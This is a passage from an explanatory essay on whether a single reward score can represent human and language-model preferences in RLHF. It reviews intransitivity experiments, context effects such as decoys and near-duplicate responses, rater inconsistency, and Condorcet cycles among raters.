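One argument for using a single score is that a chat assistant has to send the user something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if preferring an option just means choosing it, preferences are complete whenever a choice is unavoidable. On that definition, a rater who must pick one of two responses has a preference even if they think the two can't be compared. Most philosophers reject the definition because they regard preferences as judgments that explain choices.

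Choosing a response requires only a rule for picking one. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes a procedure that compares every pair of responses and returns the one with the most wins. Suppose three of five responses are acceptable, and each of these beats both unacceptable ones. Each acceptable response then has at least two wins, and each unacceptable one has at most one, so the winner is acceptable even if the three acceptable responses beat each other in a circle.

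Gustafsson discusses a rule that discards an option only if another option beats it and everything it beats. Under this rule, the candidate in the dean's office, choosing among A, B, C and "A minus $20", would discard "A minus $20" and could choose any of the other three.

The number of wins is itself a score, but it depends on which other responses are present. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each has one win, and the system breaks the tie in favour of A. If B is removed, C beats A, so removing a losing response has changed the winner. This can't happen with fixed scores. Developers may well want that stability, but a system can answer a user without it.

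According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), standard reinforcement learning algorithms require a number for every response the model tries, not just a choice of the best one. But that number could be a win rate against other responses to the same prompt, recalculated each time, rather than a permanent property of the response.

### Computation and data

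Scoring many responses individually takes fewer evaluations than comparing every pair. Scoring K responses takes K evaluations, while comparing all pairs takes K(K−1)/2. For 8 responses that means 8 evaluations against 28, and for 64 responses it means 64 against 2,016. Checking each pair in both orders would double the number of comparisons. *Think Before You Score* (2026) trains image generators with single scores, partly because needing fewer evaluations allows larger groups of candidates at each step. Its reward model still learns from comparisons, and only the generator's training relies on single scores.

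The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses only if a system needs every pair. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) includes a knockout tournament, which finds a winner among 8 responses in 7 comparisons. A knockout still takes more computation than scoring because each comparison involves reading two responses. The result can also depend on how the responses are paired. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, whichever response sits out the first round wins.

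Single scores take less compute than comparisons, but they can also be worse rewards. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compared ways of rewarding long-form writing, with a language model as the judge. Single scores led to an average result of 38.98, and comparing all pairs led to 46.25. A tournament in several rounds led to 52.28, with 21 comparisons per prompt instead of the 28 needed to compare all pairs. The judge scored responses against rubrics, so the result may not carry over to reward models trained on raters' choices.

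The stronger argument from economy is that a single score requires fewer comparisons. A hundred responses have only 99 free scores, so a chain of 99 comparisons is enough to predict the result for every pair. Fang and colleagues note that methods that only tally results locally don't use this indirect evidence.

A rough calculation shows how much fitting fewer numbers can help. By a standard approximation, each free number fitted to N comparisons adds about 1/(2N) to the average loss on new comparisons, measured with natural logarithms. For ten responses, the nine free scores add 4.5/N, and a full table of 45 preference probabilities adds 22.5/N. Suppose the preferences fit scores as badly as the two-to-one cycle does, which adds 0.057 to the average loss. The table would then predict better than the scores only after about 320 comparisons, or seven per pair. If the misfit added a tenth as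 much loss, it would take about 3,200.

Reward-model datasets, where most responses appear once, fall far short of that. But the calculation somewhat overstates the advantage of scores, because nobody trains a language model from a table. A neural network that judges pairs can also generalise between similar texts, and it may have the same number of adjustable weights as one that gives scores. The advantage of scores is then that they impose consistency, which helps to the extent that the preferences are consistent.

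Large gaps between scores also take a lot of data to learn. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) cites results that the data needed to fit Bradley-Terry scores grows exponentially with the largest score. This is because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters rarely pick the weaker response when the gap is large. They pick it about once in 149 comparisons when the gap is 5, and about once in 22,000 when it is 10. Until some rater does, no one can tell from the data whether the gap is large or enormous.

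*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reverses the argument from economy by calling the Bradley-Terry assumption "data wasteful". Its example is a group of people who are each consistent but whose pooled preferences form a cycle. "Wasteful" is fair in that case, as the two-to-one cycle showed, but less fair as a general description. Where cycles are weak and data is scarce, ignoring the cyclic part can improve predictions, since much of what looks like a cycle in a small sample is chance.

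Recent defenders of the score mostly make this modest case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as a "local approximation" that is useful because it gives a simple loss, and disclaims the idea that human values are literally scalar. Sun and colleagues don't insist on the Bradley-Terry formula. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict which responses win, and they tested the alternatives in more than 12,000 experimental setups. They need a score only to rank responses correctly, but the reversal in Xing's example is a problem even for that aim.

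How well a single score approximates preferences depends on who or what makes the comparisons, and language models now often make them. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama models on choices between gambles and found substantial evidence against transitivity in only 11 of 600 tests. The tests covered weak stochastic transitivity and a model in which choices come from a mixture of consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested strong stochastic transitivity and found that every combination of language model and dataset violated it more than chance could explain. The two results are compatible because choices can follow a single order even when no set of scores fits their percentages. A language model may therefore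 be consistent enough to pick the best of several responses, but in reinforcement learning the errors in the fitted scores carry over into training.

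## Can one person's preferences form a cycle?

If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, their preferences form a cycle, and no single score can represent them. Psychologists and economists have looked for people with such preferences since the early 1950s, mostly using gambles and imaginary job or marriage candidates. Some participants chose in cycles, but researchers still disagree about whether their preferences were cyclical or just changed from one choice to the next.

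### Winning on most criteria

In one of the first experiments, Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, described three imaginary marriage partners to 62 college students, with a different order on each of three traits:

| Partner | Intelligence | Beauty | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

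Partner A is ahead of B on intelligence and wealth, B is ahead of C on intelligence and beauty, and C is ahead of A on beauty and wealth. Anyone who chooses the partner who is ahead on most traits will therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The students saw only two partners at a time, and May didn't let them call a pair equal. According to Moscati's history *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (2004), 17 of the 62 students (27%) made circular choices, all in that direction. If they had chosen at random, about half of the cycles should have run the other way.

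Three choices per student are weak evidence for May's conclusion that no utility scale, not even an ordinal one, could represent people's preferences in many economic situations. Suppose each student judged each pair by a single trait, whichever came to mind, with all three traits equally likely. Two of the three traits favour A over B, so the student would pick A with probability 2/3, and the same goes for B over C and C over A. The chance of May's cycle would be (2/3)³, or about 30%, and the chance of the reverse cycle would be (1/3)³, or about 4%. Among 62 students, that means about 18 cycles in one direction and 2 in the other, close to the 17 and 0 that May found. Each student would have a consistent ranking at every moment, but that ranking could change between choices. We can't tell from May's data whether the students chose this way or by counting traits.

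### Differences too small to count

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky cited seven earlier experiments, including May's, that had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. He set out to produce violations, and wrote that he was not asking whether human preferences are transitive in general.

Tversky used five gambles. The first offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00. Each later gamble offered one more chance in 24 than the one before it and a prize 25 cents smaller, so the last offered 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the odds only as a black sector on a disc, which made neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to pay. Tversky expected people choosing between neighbouring gambles to ignore the small difference in odds and take the bigger prize. He expected them to take the better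 odds when choosing between the first and last gambles, because that difference was obvious.

Tversky tried this on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One participant took the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the first gamble over the last only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices, and five of these cycles were significant in his statistical test. One participant explained afterwards that they had chosen by the prize when the gambles were close and by the odds when they were far apart. When asked, they said they did not think this could make their choices circular, but were not sure.

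Tversky called the rule a lexicographic semiorder. The person chooses by the most important criterion if the options differ on it by more than some threshold, and otherwise by the next criterion. The coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar but can taste two has the same kind of threshold. Tversky also imagined someone buying a basic car for $2,089 who adds power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each costs little compared with the car. The price reaches $2,593, and the buyer realises they would rather have the basic car than pay $504 for the extras. People rarely go back and compare the final option with the first, so they could have cycles like this without noticing.

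A second experiment used imaginary college applicants who differed in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again selected participants, 15 out of 36, and tailored the applicants to each person's apparent threshold. Cycles occurred in 31% of all sets of three applicants. The threshold rule predicted 30%, while the best-fitting transitive preferences, with some randomness in the choices, predicted 20%.

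### Rankings that change

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that most of these cycles are illusions. They describe a student who offers an advisor a choice of two out of three meeting places each time they meet. The advisor teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so on any given day the advisor ranks all three places consistently by distance. When the choices from all three days are combined, they look like a cycle, because the advisor picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30.

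In one mixture model, every choice follows some complete, consistent ranking, but the ranking can differ from one choice to the next. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* applies the same idea to language models' choices.

The mixture model still rules some things out. Writing P(A,B) for the probability of choosing A over B, it requires that

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

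for any three options. Suppose someone ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time. Both must be true at least 80% of the time, and whenever both are true, A is also above C. If this person chose A over C only 70% of the time, changing rankings couldn't explain it, even though the majority choices contain no cycle. The two-to-one cycle, on the other hand, is just within the limit, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If all three preferences in a cycle are equally strong, changing rankings can explain the cycle only up to that strength. A cycle in which each preference holds 90% of the time would be strong evidence of circular preferences.

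Regenwetter and colleagues also point to a statistical error in Tversky's paper, which Iverson and Falmagne corrected in 1985. Tversky had used a standard significance test that is not valid when the best-fitting probabilities lie on the edge of what the hypothesis allows. With the right test, only one participant significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

The mixture model explains Tversky's gamble data about as well. Six of the eight participants had percentages outside its limits, but chance could plausibly account for all but one of these deviations. The participant who chose the first gamble over the last only 15% of the time broke six of the model's 20 inequalities, but chance alone would produce a misfit at least that large about a third of the time.

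Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the gamble experiment with 18 people not selected in advance. They used updated versions of Tversky's gambles, gambles with equal average winnings, and gambles for prizes such as movie rentals and paperbacks. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices, both from the same person, violated the model significantly. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag two or three on average even if everyone's rankings were consistent. In simulations, the test detected 77% of violations, but the simulated violations were spread over all possible sets of percentages, and many were probably larger than a subtle cycle would produce.

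The same data show why counting cycles can mislead. One participant's choices formed a cycle in 49 of 200 sets of three, about as many as coin flips would produce, yet that participant's choice percentages fit the mixture model perfectly.

### What the reanalysis leaves open

A person's choices can fit the mixture model perfectly even if they never have a consistent ranking. For example, someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and the reverse the other half. They would then choose each option half the time in every pair, which fits the model. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of circular preferences might also explain their data, but they prefer their own model because it is simpler.

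The psychologist Michael Birnbaum replied in 2011 that the percentages leave out the most useful evidence, the combinations of choices that a person makes together. He also objected to the assumption that each choice is independent of the one before. In his approach, a person keeps the same preferences throughout a block of trials but sometimes makes mistakes. Someone whose preferences really form a cycle should then show the same circular pattern when they repeat the choices within a block.

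Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, had already criticised Tversky's analysis for not allowing participants to have different true preference orders. In further tests with gambles, Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit any version of the threshold rule. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how to test for cycles, and neither thinks that most people choose between gambles the way Tversky described.

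Some results favour real cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues report that a 2005 reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson supported Tversky's conclusion over several alternatives, although the mixture model wasn't among them. Later experimenters designed lotteries for which a cycle was the most common pattern, even after considering explanations based on variable but transitive preferences. Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, cite reports of cycles as recent as 2021 and call them a recurring finding, but note the debate about how common they are. The evidence suggests that carefully chosen options can produce cycles in some people, but that cycles are uncommon when neither the options nor the participants were chosen to produce them.

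### Could responses produce cycles?

Responses can differ in accuracy, tone and length, so either mechanism could apply to them. Suppose response A is accurate but curt, B is friendlier but has one minor error, and C is friendlier still but has two. A rater who overlooks one extra error prefers B to A and C to B, but may prefer A to C because two errors are too many. A majority cycle needs only three responses whose ranks on accuracy, warmth and brevity follow the same pattern as May's ranks on intelligence, beauty and wealth.

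Tversky proved that cycles don't require anyone to ignore anything. He considered people who compare options one criterion at a time, decide how much each advantage counts, and add up the results. With three or more criteria, this method guarantees transitive preferences only if each advantage counts in exact proportion to its size. For example, suppose a rater gives extra weight to large differences by squaring them:

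| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A's lead over B in accuracy counts as 9, while B's leads in warmth and brevity count as 4 each, so A wins by 9 to 8. B likewise beats C by 9 to 8 because of its lead in warmth. C beats A by 16 to 2, mainly because it is much shorter, and this completes a cycle that no single score can represent. A rater who counted differences in proportion to their size would add up the grades, and the totals would be a score that ranks C first with 9, B second with 8 and A last with 7.

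A rater who follows one of these rules can have circular preferences among three responses only if each response is better than each of the others on at least one criterion. This could happen with good responses that have different strengths.

How the options are presented probably matters too. Tversky expected people to compare criterion by criterion when the information is arranged that way, and to judge each option as a whole when they see the options one at a time. A rater who reads two long responses from start to finish may come closer to judging each as a whole, which would make cycles less likely than in experiments with discs and charts.

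Some evidence suggests that adding up grades on separate criteria predicts preferences about as well as more flexible methods. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) graded long answers on nine criteria, including coherence and completeness, and used a weighted sum of the grades to predict which of two answers people had preferred. The sum was right 68% of the time, and three language models acting as judges were right 68% to 69%. A weighted sum gives each answer a single score, so it can't produce cycles. But it mispredicted almost a third of the choices, and the choices came from many people, so the result is only weak evidence about whether any one person's preferences form a cycle.

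### The missing experiment

A direct test would have the same rater compare at least three responses to one prompt, two at a time. Published cycle rates from such tests are very scarce, and they can rarely be calculated from ordinary training data. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human comparisons but reported cycle rates only for the language models that acted as judges.

Any such test would also have to allow for careless or wavering answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Even when they had first called one response *much* better, they chose it again only 74% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in a dataset where people gave scores instead, the typical rater gave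 conflicting scores on more than half of the similar cases they had judged.

If mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, 68% agreement means people pick the response they don't really prefer about one time in five. At that rate, a rater with a consistent ranking of three responses would still appear to have a cycle 16% of the time. Choosing at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. A study that found cycles in 15% of cases would therefore not be evidence of circular preferences.

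Repeating the comparisons would distinguish real cycles from mistakes much better than counting cycles once. With the same error rate, a cycle caused by mistakes would recur in the same direction only about 11% of the time, while a real one would recur about half the time. Moscati describes a similar test that the sociologist Arnold Rose ran in 1957. Rose asked 74 students which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, then asked them again two months later. All but three students produced cycles, but more than 90% of the cycles from the first round were gone in the second. The rest involved crimes that the student had ranked close together. Rose concluded that nearly all the cycles came from carelessness or near-ties.

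Papers on language models often treat the question as settled, and many cite Tversky. Even before language models, Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the paper that corrected its statistics. Raheja and Pochhi state that human preferences exhibit cycles, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) calls them "often intransitive", though its own reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula as an approximation. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests its alternative on a dataset of cyclic preferences, but the cycles are artificial. The researchers built them from responses rated separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, changing which quality determined the preference from one pair to the next. The dataset can show whether a model can learn cycles, but it contains no rater whose own choices formed one.

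## Do preferences depend on the alternatives and on how people are asked?

A reward model takes a prompt and one response as input, so its score can't change with the other responses on offer or with the question that raters answer. People's choices change with both. Some of these changes are mistakes that a more careful procedure would prevent, but others would remain no matter how carefully developers asked.

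### Adding a third option

*Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2018) lists three well-known effects of adding an option to a choice. Suppose people are choosing between response A, which is thorough but long, and response B, which is short but lacks detail.

- Attraction effect: the new response is even longer than A and no more thorough. It is plainly worse than A but not plainly worse than B, and more people now choose A. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) calls such an option an asymmetrically dominated decoy.
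- Compromise effect: the new response is much longer and much more thorough than A. This makes A the middle option, and more people choose it.
- Similarity effect: the new response is short and thin, like B. It takes most of its choices from B, because people who like short responses now split between the two.

The similarity effect can occur even if each person has a fixed ranking and picks the highest-ranked response available. Fixed rankings can't explain the attraction effect, because under them a new option can lower A's share but never raise it. So if A's share rises from 50% to 60% when the decoy is added, some people must prefer A to B only because the decoy is there.

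Marketing researchers study these effects with consumer products, and people reading long answers may behave differently. Raters usually see only two responses at a time, so there is no third response to act as a decoy. But developers sometimes collect choices from larger sets, where even the similarity effect can cause a reward model to learn the wrong scores.

### Why near-duplicates matter

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, examine the formula that developers use when raters pick a favourite from several responses:

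P(A chosen) = e^r(A) / (the sum of e^score over all the responses on offer)

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With more, the odds of choosing A over B are still e^(r(A) − r(B)), whatever else is available. This property is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the "IIA" of the title. (Arrow's theorem on voting has a condition of the same name, but it concerns group rankings.)

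Xu and colleagues give a counterexample to the formula, using three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". In their example, half of people love dogs, half love cats, and the cat lovers don't care which word they get. People split evenly between "dog" and "cat", so those two responses must have equal scores, and so must "cat" and "feline", because nobody prefers one to the other. The formula therefore predicts that each response will get a third of the choices when all three are offered. But "dog" would still get half and the other two a quarter each, so adding a synonym for "cat" changes the odds of "dog" against "cat" from 1:1 to 2:1.

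The formula would be right if, apart from the average scores, how much each person likes one response were unrelated to how much they like the others. Near-duplicates break that assumption because anyone who likes one will like the other, and they are common in text because almost any response can be reworded. Scores can still represent each person's preferences in the example. The formula fails because it uses one set of scores for two groups of people.

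Adding a near-duplicate response can reverse which style gets the higher score. Suppose 60% of people like one style and 40% like another. Responses A and A′ are near-duplicates in the popular style, and C is in the other. Raters who pick a favourite from all three choose A 30% of the time, A′ 30% and C 40%. C's fitted score is therefore higher than A's or A′'s by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, and reinforcement learning will push the language model towards the less popular style. If raters had seen only A and C, A would have scored higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

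In general, a style's score rises when people choose it more often than they would by picking at random. Suppose a language model writes in the popular style 80% of the time and raters see four of its responses at once. Among sets that contain both styles, the popular one makes up 66% of the responses on average, but raters choose it only 60% of the time, so its score falls below that of the other style. A model that mostly writes what people want can therefore be penalised for it.

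Xu and colleagues tested this with answers to "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 simulated the raters, who looked for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. A reward model trained on pairs correctly predicted about 70% of the choices on new pairs. When each training comparison contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The simulated raters had picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both cases, but in the second case GPT-4 had written 75% of the answers.

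The test used one prompt and no human raters, and Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced in ordinary training on pairs. They suggest splitting a choice among several responses into pairwise choices. Splitting wouldn't help in the example with A, A′ and C if raters only name a favourite, because C would still beat A by 40 to 30. Full rankings would help, because everyone who likes the popular style would put A above C, and A would win by 60 to 40. InstructGPT's raters gave full rankings, so its training data avoided this problem.

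Some training methods go wrong even when people compare responses in pairs. These methods score a response by the logarithm of its probability, aiming to make the language model express each idea as often as people prefer it. Suppose the idea that 60% of people prefer has 10 equivalent wordings, and the other idea has 100. Training makes each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. The total probabilities of the two ideas are then in the ratio 15 to 100, so the model expresses the popular idea only 13% of the time. Long ideas have more possible wordings, so Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long responses.

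### Answers that depend on the question

People can also give different answers about the same two options when the question changes. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several decades of such findings. In a preference reversal, people choose A over B but give B the higher rating. A reward model trained on their choices would rank A first and one trained on their ratings would rank B first, even if each set of answers was internally consistent. In a framing effect, people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate".

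Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever comes to mind. Sometimes they may have no preference at all. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks on raters: whether a person gives the same answer later, whether the answer stays the same when the wording changes, whether it depends on the order of presentation, and whether it fits the person's answers to related questions. These checks can't show that raters are judging the intended quality, because a rater who reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "supportive" would pass all four.

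In one dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that 25 of these exchanges gave no real basis for a preference. For example, one rater scored a plain reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 cases involved competing considerations. One rater scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

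In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Errors like these matter more because they don't appear to cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters in the second dataset gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the rest, and removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes the pooled judgment too permissive. That is plausible, but a person who rates nearly everything at 100 will look consistent even if they don't read carefully. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes, so the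 18.6% probably overstates the effect of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

Rewording the instructions seems to affect people's ratings less. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten people rated 650 items under differently worded versions of the same instructions. Their agreement was 0.80, where 1 is perfect. An earlier study cited in the paper found that paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72.

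### Do raters know what they chose, and why?

If raters partly make up their preferences on the spot, those preferences may not last long. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with 50 people who each chose the better response in 20 pairs. In four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their selection, and asked them to justify it. They pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments had found similar rates with photographs of faces.

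The experiment is weaker evidence about training data than the 91% failure rate implies, because Wu swapped the responses only after the raters had made their choices. A rater could have had a good reason for choosing one of two unfamiliar texts and later forgotten which one they chose. The page also showed only one response, which made the swap harder to notice. In 69 cases, the rater didn't report a swap but gave a justification that fitted their original choice. The justification fitted the substitute in 42 cases and was too vague to match to either response in 71. At least some raters therefore retained part of their original judgment, but many could defend the opposite choice just as readily.

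Wu also reversed some of the labels in a training dataset. Reversing 10% of them lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. A developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss many arbitrary labels.

People's general statements about what they value may not match their ratings. In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 1,396 people first said how much they cared about seven qualities, including factuality, safety and creativity, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. The survey hadn't mentioned length, but length had the strongest link to the ratings of any feature measured. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points out of 100, after controlling for other features and for which model wrote the response.

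Much of the apparent gap between what people say they value and what they reward may come from poor measures of the qualities they had in mind, rather than from people misreporting their priorities. Chen and colleagues first measured each quality from the text itself, for example by counting cautionary phrases as a sign of safety. On these measures, people who gave a quality higher priority hardly rewarded it more than others did. But when Chen and colleagues measured the qualities by how other participants perceived each language model, people did give higher ratings to models that were strong on the qualities they cared about. Specific requests were also informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

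### What an even split means

Raters can also miss a difference that they would care about if they saw it. Xing models this with one equation:

log odds of preferring A to B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The values are those a rater would assign after careful thought. Attention measures how much the difference in value affects the comparison, and the default covers influences unrelated to value, such as a habit of picking the response on the left.

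If there is no default, attention is 1 and A is better by 0.2, about 55% of raters will prefer A. The split is the same if A is better by 4 but attention is only 0.05, because the product is still 0.2. Xing calls the first comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The Bradley-Terry model gives A and B nearly equal scores in both cases. Nearly equal scores are harmless if both responses are about equally good, but not if one contains a dangerous error that few raters notice.

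More raters wouldn't solve this, because comparisons alone don't statistically identify the values. Suppose 73% prefer A, so the log odds are 1. A may be better by 1 with attention at 1, or better by 10 with attention at 0.1. Or B may be better by 1, with full attention and a default of 2 in favour of A. All three explanations predict the same choices. Xing proves that for any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data perfectly.

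Ruling out defaults helps only partly, because any set of values that ranks every compared pair as the majority does will still fit. The comparisons can therefore show which response is better but not by how much, and reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps. When attention is low, even the order can take a lot of data to establish. For two close responses, it would take roughly 400 times as many verdicts at an attention of 0.05 as at an attention of 1.

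If attention were the same for every pair, the values could be recovered up to their scale. But attention may vary between pairs, and when it does, the fitted scores can even reverse the order of the values. Xing recommends collecting other evidence, such as how long raters take, and studying what happens when they get more time, information or help from an AI system. If an even split moves to 80–20 once raters can check the facts, the responses differed in a way the raters couldn't see before.

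### Could a better procedure find a stable score?

In Xing's model, every response has a true value for raters to discover. On this view, most of the effects described so far are measurement errors, and a better procedure would reveal a stable score. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that such a score always exists. They report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

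How preferences are collected affects what people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short drives in a video game that awards points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. They tested two theories, that people prefer the drive that earned more points and that they prefer the drive with better decisions. Showing people the calculation behind one theory, or training them to follow it, brought their choices close to that theory. Changing only the wording of the question also moved their choices toward the theory, but less reliably. In a follow-up, people trained on one theory didn't apply it in a new setting, possibly because they were tired.

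These results only partly support the optimists. The points in the game stayed the same, yet people's choices moved towards whichever theory the researchers had picked. Training can therefore make raters' answers fit a score without showing that their preferences fit it beforehand. It would be better evidence if several careful, independently designed procedures led to the same ranking.

That seems likely when raters have overlooked something. Given time and a way to check facts, most people would presumably agree that a response with a dangerous error is worse. The neutral answer about Kanye is different because it is both balanced and evasive, and more time won't settle which matters more. A developer could make the scores more stable by telling raters to reward balance, but the developer would then be deciding which matters more.

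Another remedy is to keep only strong preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called a response *slightly* better preferred it again only 59% of the time, barely more often than chance. The researchers therefore built and tested their reward model on only the clearer preferences, 291 of 673. This removes much of the noise, but also most of the evidence about how to choose between responses of similar quality.

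### What a score could learn from the prompt and the user

A reward model already reads the prompt, and a developer could also give it information about the user. This would deal with some of these effects but not others:

| What affects the answer | Could the score account for it? |
|---|---|
| The kind of request | Yes |
| Lasting differences between people | Yes, with enough data about each person |
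| A steady liking for a familiar format | Yes, but as if it were quality |
| Choosing versus rating, or the wording of the question | Only if the model also knows what raters were answering |
| Passing moods and thoughts | No, it can only average over them |
| Differences that raters miss | No |
| The other responses on offer | No |

In the pet example, knowing whether the user loves dogs or cats removes the problem. Chen and colleagues found that length counted for more in real ratings when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. Its weight also varied between people, with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven would prefer the shorter response, other things being equal.

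Learning one person's weights is much harder than showing that people differ. Most participants had only about six conversations, and weights estimated from half of a person's conversations barely correlated with weights from the other half. The starting accuracy for predicting which response a person would rate higher was 65.8%. The most useful personal information raised it by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. These results might differ with more conversations per person.

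To account for the other options, the score has to take them as an input. Pfannschmidt and colleagues propose a model in which an option's score is the average of the support it gets from each other option present. In their example, option *a* gets 0.7 from *b*, 0.5 from *c* and 0.1 from *d*, while *b* gets 0.2 from *a*, 0.8 from *c* and 0.9 from *d*. When *c* is the third option, *a* scores 0.60 and *b* scores 0.50. Replacing *c* with *d* changes these scores to 0.40 and 0.55, which reverses their order. Such a model could reproduce an attraction effect, but a response's score would then depend on the other responses present as well as on the response itself.

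A shop that displays several products together might want a score that depends on the alternatives. A chat assistant usually shows the user one response, so its developer has more use for a score that ignores the alternatives. Raters' comparisons may still be a poor way to obtain one. A rater may notice that a response lacks a warning only because the response next to it has one, while a user who sees only the first response may not notice the omission.

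## How often do majority preferences form cycles?

Even if every rater has a consistent ranking of the responses to a prompt, and neither the wording of the question nor the other responses on offer can change it, most raters can prefer A to B, most can prefer B to C, and most can prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. No single score can match all three majority preferences, so the case for reward models depends partly on how often these Condorcet cycles occur.

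### Three raters, three responses

Three raters are enough to produce a cycle:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever response gets the top score, two of the three raters prefer the same alternative to it.

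Three raters can each rank three responses in six ways, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible sets of rankings. Of these, 12 (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. Each of the three preferences in a cycle needs at least two votes, which makes six votes in all. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so each rater must agree with exactly two, and each must disagree with a different one. This happens only if each rater holds a different one of the three rankings in the table, and those rankings can be assigned to the raters in six ways. Another six sets of rankings produce the reverse cycle.

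By the same reasoning, the three majorities can average at most 2/3, however many raters there are. That limit also applied to one person whose ranking changes.

The chance of a cycle is 5.6% if all 216 sets are equally likely. It rises to 8.8% if many raters each pick a ranking at random, according to *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003). Real raters don't pick rankings at random, so these numbers are only a baseline.

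### Many responses

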